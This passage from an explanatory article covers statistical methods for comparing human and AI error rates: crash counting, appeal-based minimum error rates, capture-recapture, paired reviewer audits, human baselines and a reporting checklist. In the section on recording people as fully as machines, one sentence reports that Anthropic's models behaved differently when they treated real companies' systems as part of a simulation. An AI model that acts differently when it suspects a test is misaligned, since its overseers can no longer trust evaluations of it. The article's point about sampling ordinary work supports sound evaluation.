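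They also warn about a counting mistake that would remain even if everyone reported every crash. A robotaxi company counts each crash that involves one of its cars. If researchers count a collision between two human drivers as one crash but divide by the miles both drove, they understate how often each driver crashes. Nationally, counting every vehicle in a crash gives a rate 1.8 times as high as counting each crash once, so this mistake could make a robotaxi that is safer than human drivers look more dangerous.

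Where some bias is likely to remain, Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to test different assumptions, to err towards underestimating the safety of automated cars, or both. This advice is more credible because it goes against the interests of those among them who worked for Waymo and Cruise. Erring against the machine makes sense for a regulator whose main worry is approving a dangerous car. It suits a firm choosing between workers less well, because rejecting the more accurate one also leads to errors. Testing different assumptions would give the firm a range of results with which to weigh both risks.

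A fair comparison has to divide errors by the amount of work done, but that is not enough. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out, a per-mile comparison depends on how closely the human figures match the places and conditions in which the automated cars drove.

### A minimum from successful appeals

Appeals miss many wrong decisions, but Agarwal and colleagues at Meta show that they can still be used to calculate a minimum error rate. In the hypothetical case described earlier, a platform promises that at most 3% of its software's removals will be wrong, or 30,000 out of a million. It then reverses 4.7%, or 47,000, on appeal. If those reversals were justified, at least 47,000 removals were wrong and the platform has broken its promise, because wrong removals that nobody appealed can only add to the total.

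The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal to finish. In this example, the count passes 30,000 when about 64% of the reversals have come in. But a reversal counts only if it concerns one of the million removals and the second reviewer applied the same policy to the same evidence. If the platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, or because the user has supplied new information, a reversal doesn't show that the original removal was wrong.

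The method can't show that a platform's error rate is low. A platform that reversed only 10,000 removals could still have a true error rate above 3%. Agarwal and colleagues' work is also purely theoretical, with no results from any real platform.

Minimum error rates alone can't show whether people or AI make more errors. If a platform reversed 4.7% of the software's removals and 2% of those by human moderators, the moderators could still have the higher true error rate, because users may appeal less often when a human made the decision. To show that the moderators were more accurate, the platform would need a maximum for their error rate that was below the software's minimum of 4.7%. It could estimate that maximum with a random audit.

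Appeals can reveal a fault in such an audit. If an audit concludes that at most 40,000 removals were wrong and the platform has justifiably reversed 47,000, the audit's limit must be too low. But the absence of such a conflict isn't evidence of good moderation because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a sound audit will rarely produce a limit below the true number, however bad the moderation is.

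### Estimating missed errors from the overlap of two checks

Biologists sometimes estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a later catch. *Capture–recapture* applies this idea to errors. Suppose two independent checks each find 50 errors, with 25 in common. Each check found half of the errors that the other found, so each probably found about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 100.

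The estimate is too low if both checks tend to find the same obvious errors, and the shortfall can be large. Suppose a worker makes 100 errors, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. Each check has a 90% chance of finding an obvious error and a 10% chance of finding a subtle one. On average, each check finds 42 errors, and both find about 33 of the same ones. The estimated total is 42 × 42 ÷ 33, or about 53, so the estimate leaves out nearly half of the errors.

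If another worker also made 100 errors, but each check had a 42% chance of finding each one, the estimate would be about 100. A firm could then conclude that one worker made half as many errors as the other, though both made 100. An AI system that makes a few absurd mistakes and many plausible ones could have its errors underestimated in this way. When the checks find more of the same errors than chance would produce, the estimate is still useful as a rough minimum.

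### Testing a human reviewer and an AI reviewer

The same principles apply when the job is to catch errors rather than do the original work. Suppose that a person and an AI system each review the same 1,000 items, of which 50 contain an error:

| | Human reviewer | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 30 | 80 |
| Flagged items that are wrong | 25 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right (*precision*) | 83% | 50% |
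| Errors missed | 25 | 10 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 80% |
| Correct items flagged | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 40 of 950 (4.2%) |

A manager who checks only the flagged items will see a precision of 83% for the person and 50% for the AI system, and may well prefer the person. Each reviewer's missed errors are among the items they passed, 970 for the person and 920 for the AI system. If an auditor checks a random 300 of the items each reviewer passed, they will find on average about 8 errors missed by the person and 3 missed by the AI system. Scaling those numbers up to all the passed items gives about 25 missed errors for the person and 10 for the AI system.

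The numbers are so small that a single pair of samples could easily give a misleading result. If the two reviewers had checked separate sets of items, the firm would need to audit about 1,270 of the items each one passed to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in their rates of missed errors.

When a person and an AI system review the same items, the firm can learn much more from their flags. Suppose both caught 22 of the errors, the person alone caught 3, the AI system alone caught 18, and neither caught the remaining 7. An auditor who checks every item that either reviewer flagged will find 43 errors, including 18 that the person missed and 3 that the AI system missed. If the reviewers were equally good at catching errors, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would be very unlikely (p = 0.0015).

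The 7 errors that both reviewers missed don't affect the difference between them, but the firm needs to know about these errors to decide whether either reviewer is good enough. They are among the more than 900 items that both reviewers passed. A random sample of 300 of those items would contain two or three of the errors on average, and would contain none about 6% of the time. Finding no errors in the sample would therefore be weak evidence that none remained.

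The auditor should get flagged and passed items mixed together, without knowing who flagged which. Otherwise, the auditor may search the flagged items harder or be reluctant to contradict a reviewer.

Which reviewer the firm should use depends on how much harm their mistakes do. The AI system catches 15 more errors than the person but raises 35 more false alarms. If dismissing a false alarm takes five minutes, the extra ones take 175 minutes, or about 12 minutes for each additional error caught. The AI system is the better choice if a typical missed error harms the firm more than losing 12 minutes of work, assuming the two cost the same to run. Using both would catch 43 of the 50 errors.

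That calculation gives every missed error the same weight. If the person's 25 misses were all misspelt addresses and the AI system's 10 included several payments to the wrong company, the person might be the safer reviewer. Someone who doesn't know which reviewer missed each error should grade how serious it was, using definitions the firm wrote before seeing the results. Scanlon and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that a car with few minor crashes will have few serious ones, because the causes may differ.

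### Who the people are and how long they get

A person who catches half the errors at one minute per item might catch most of them at five minutes. The time allowed can therefore determine whether people or AI score higher, but researchers seldom report it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports of 101 benchmarks for AI models that work with images. Of these, 49 included a *human baseline*, meaning results from people for comparison, and only one stated a time limit for them.

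Human baselines often have other weaknesses. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, summarise a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that researchers often used small groups or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, and reported no uncertainty. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite Wei and colleagues to point out that developers may describe a model as better than the average human without defining how expert those humans were.

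A firm choosing between an AI system and human workers should test the people who would otherwise do the job, with their usual tools and at their usual speed. To find out what people can do at their best, it can repeat the test with more time. An AI system that beats staff only when they are rushed may still be worth using, but hiring more staff could also solve the problem by giving each person more time.

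The AI system needs an equally exact description. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that tested language models. Only 18.4% of those with full text available gave the date of the test. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. *Frontier Lag* also estimates that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A firm could therefore read that "AI" is worse than its staff when the paper tested a cheap model that the supplier has since replaced.

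### Recording people as fully as machines

Auditors can fairly compare the errors of a clerk and an AI system by looking only at the finished invoices and the suppliers' documents for both. The firm doesn't need to match the AI system's log by recording the clerk's screen, keystrokes and phone calls, which would seriously intrude on her privacy and capture private information about customers. The firm can still use the log later to find out why the AI system made its errors.

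People may also work more carefully when they know they are being checked, so a special audit could understate their usual error rate. The firm can avoid this by sampling work finished before it announced the comparison. For future work, it can tell staff that it audits a small share of tasks year-round, without saying which ones. An AI system may also behave differently if it takes a task for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they treated real companies' systems as part of a simulation, so its sample should come from ordinary work too.

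Staff who could lose their jobs over an audit have a reason to argue errors away, as they do with an error log, and much as states argued away errors in SNAP. Outside auditors would help, as would a promise not to discipline anyone for errors found in the sample. Reporting results only for groups gives individuals some protection, but not the clerk in the invoice firm, because she is the only person in her group. She should at least be able to see and dispute the errors counted against her, and whoever is responsible for the AI system should be able to do the same for its errors.

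### A reporting checklist

The RAVE checklist has fifteen recommendations on the validity, transparency and interpretation of crash studies. McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, which asks how researchers recruited the people in a human baseline, how they got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the AI test. Combined with the lessons from SNAP and from Wei and colleagues' review, these suggest that a report comparing people with AI should state:

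- which tasks each did, how many, when, and how the firm assigned or selected them;
- how many people took part, how the firm recruited them, how experienced they were, and what time and tools they had;
- the AI system's exact version and settings, the date of the test, and whether anyone corrected its output before the count;
- what counted as an error, including any minimum size, and whether the judges knew who had done the work;
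- what share of each one's work somebody checked, and how thoroughly;
- the estimated detection probability and false-record rate for each, or the break-even value if nobody has measured them;
- errors per unit of work at each level of severity, with the uncertainty, and a paired analysis if both did the same cases;
- for reviewers, the errors found in a random sample of the items they passed, as well as their false alarms;
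- who paid for the comparison, who decided disputed errors, and what either stood to gain from the result.
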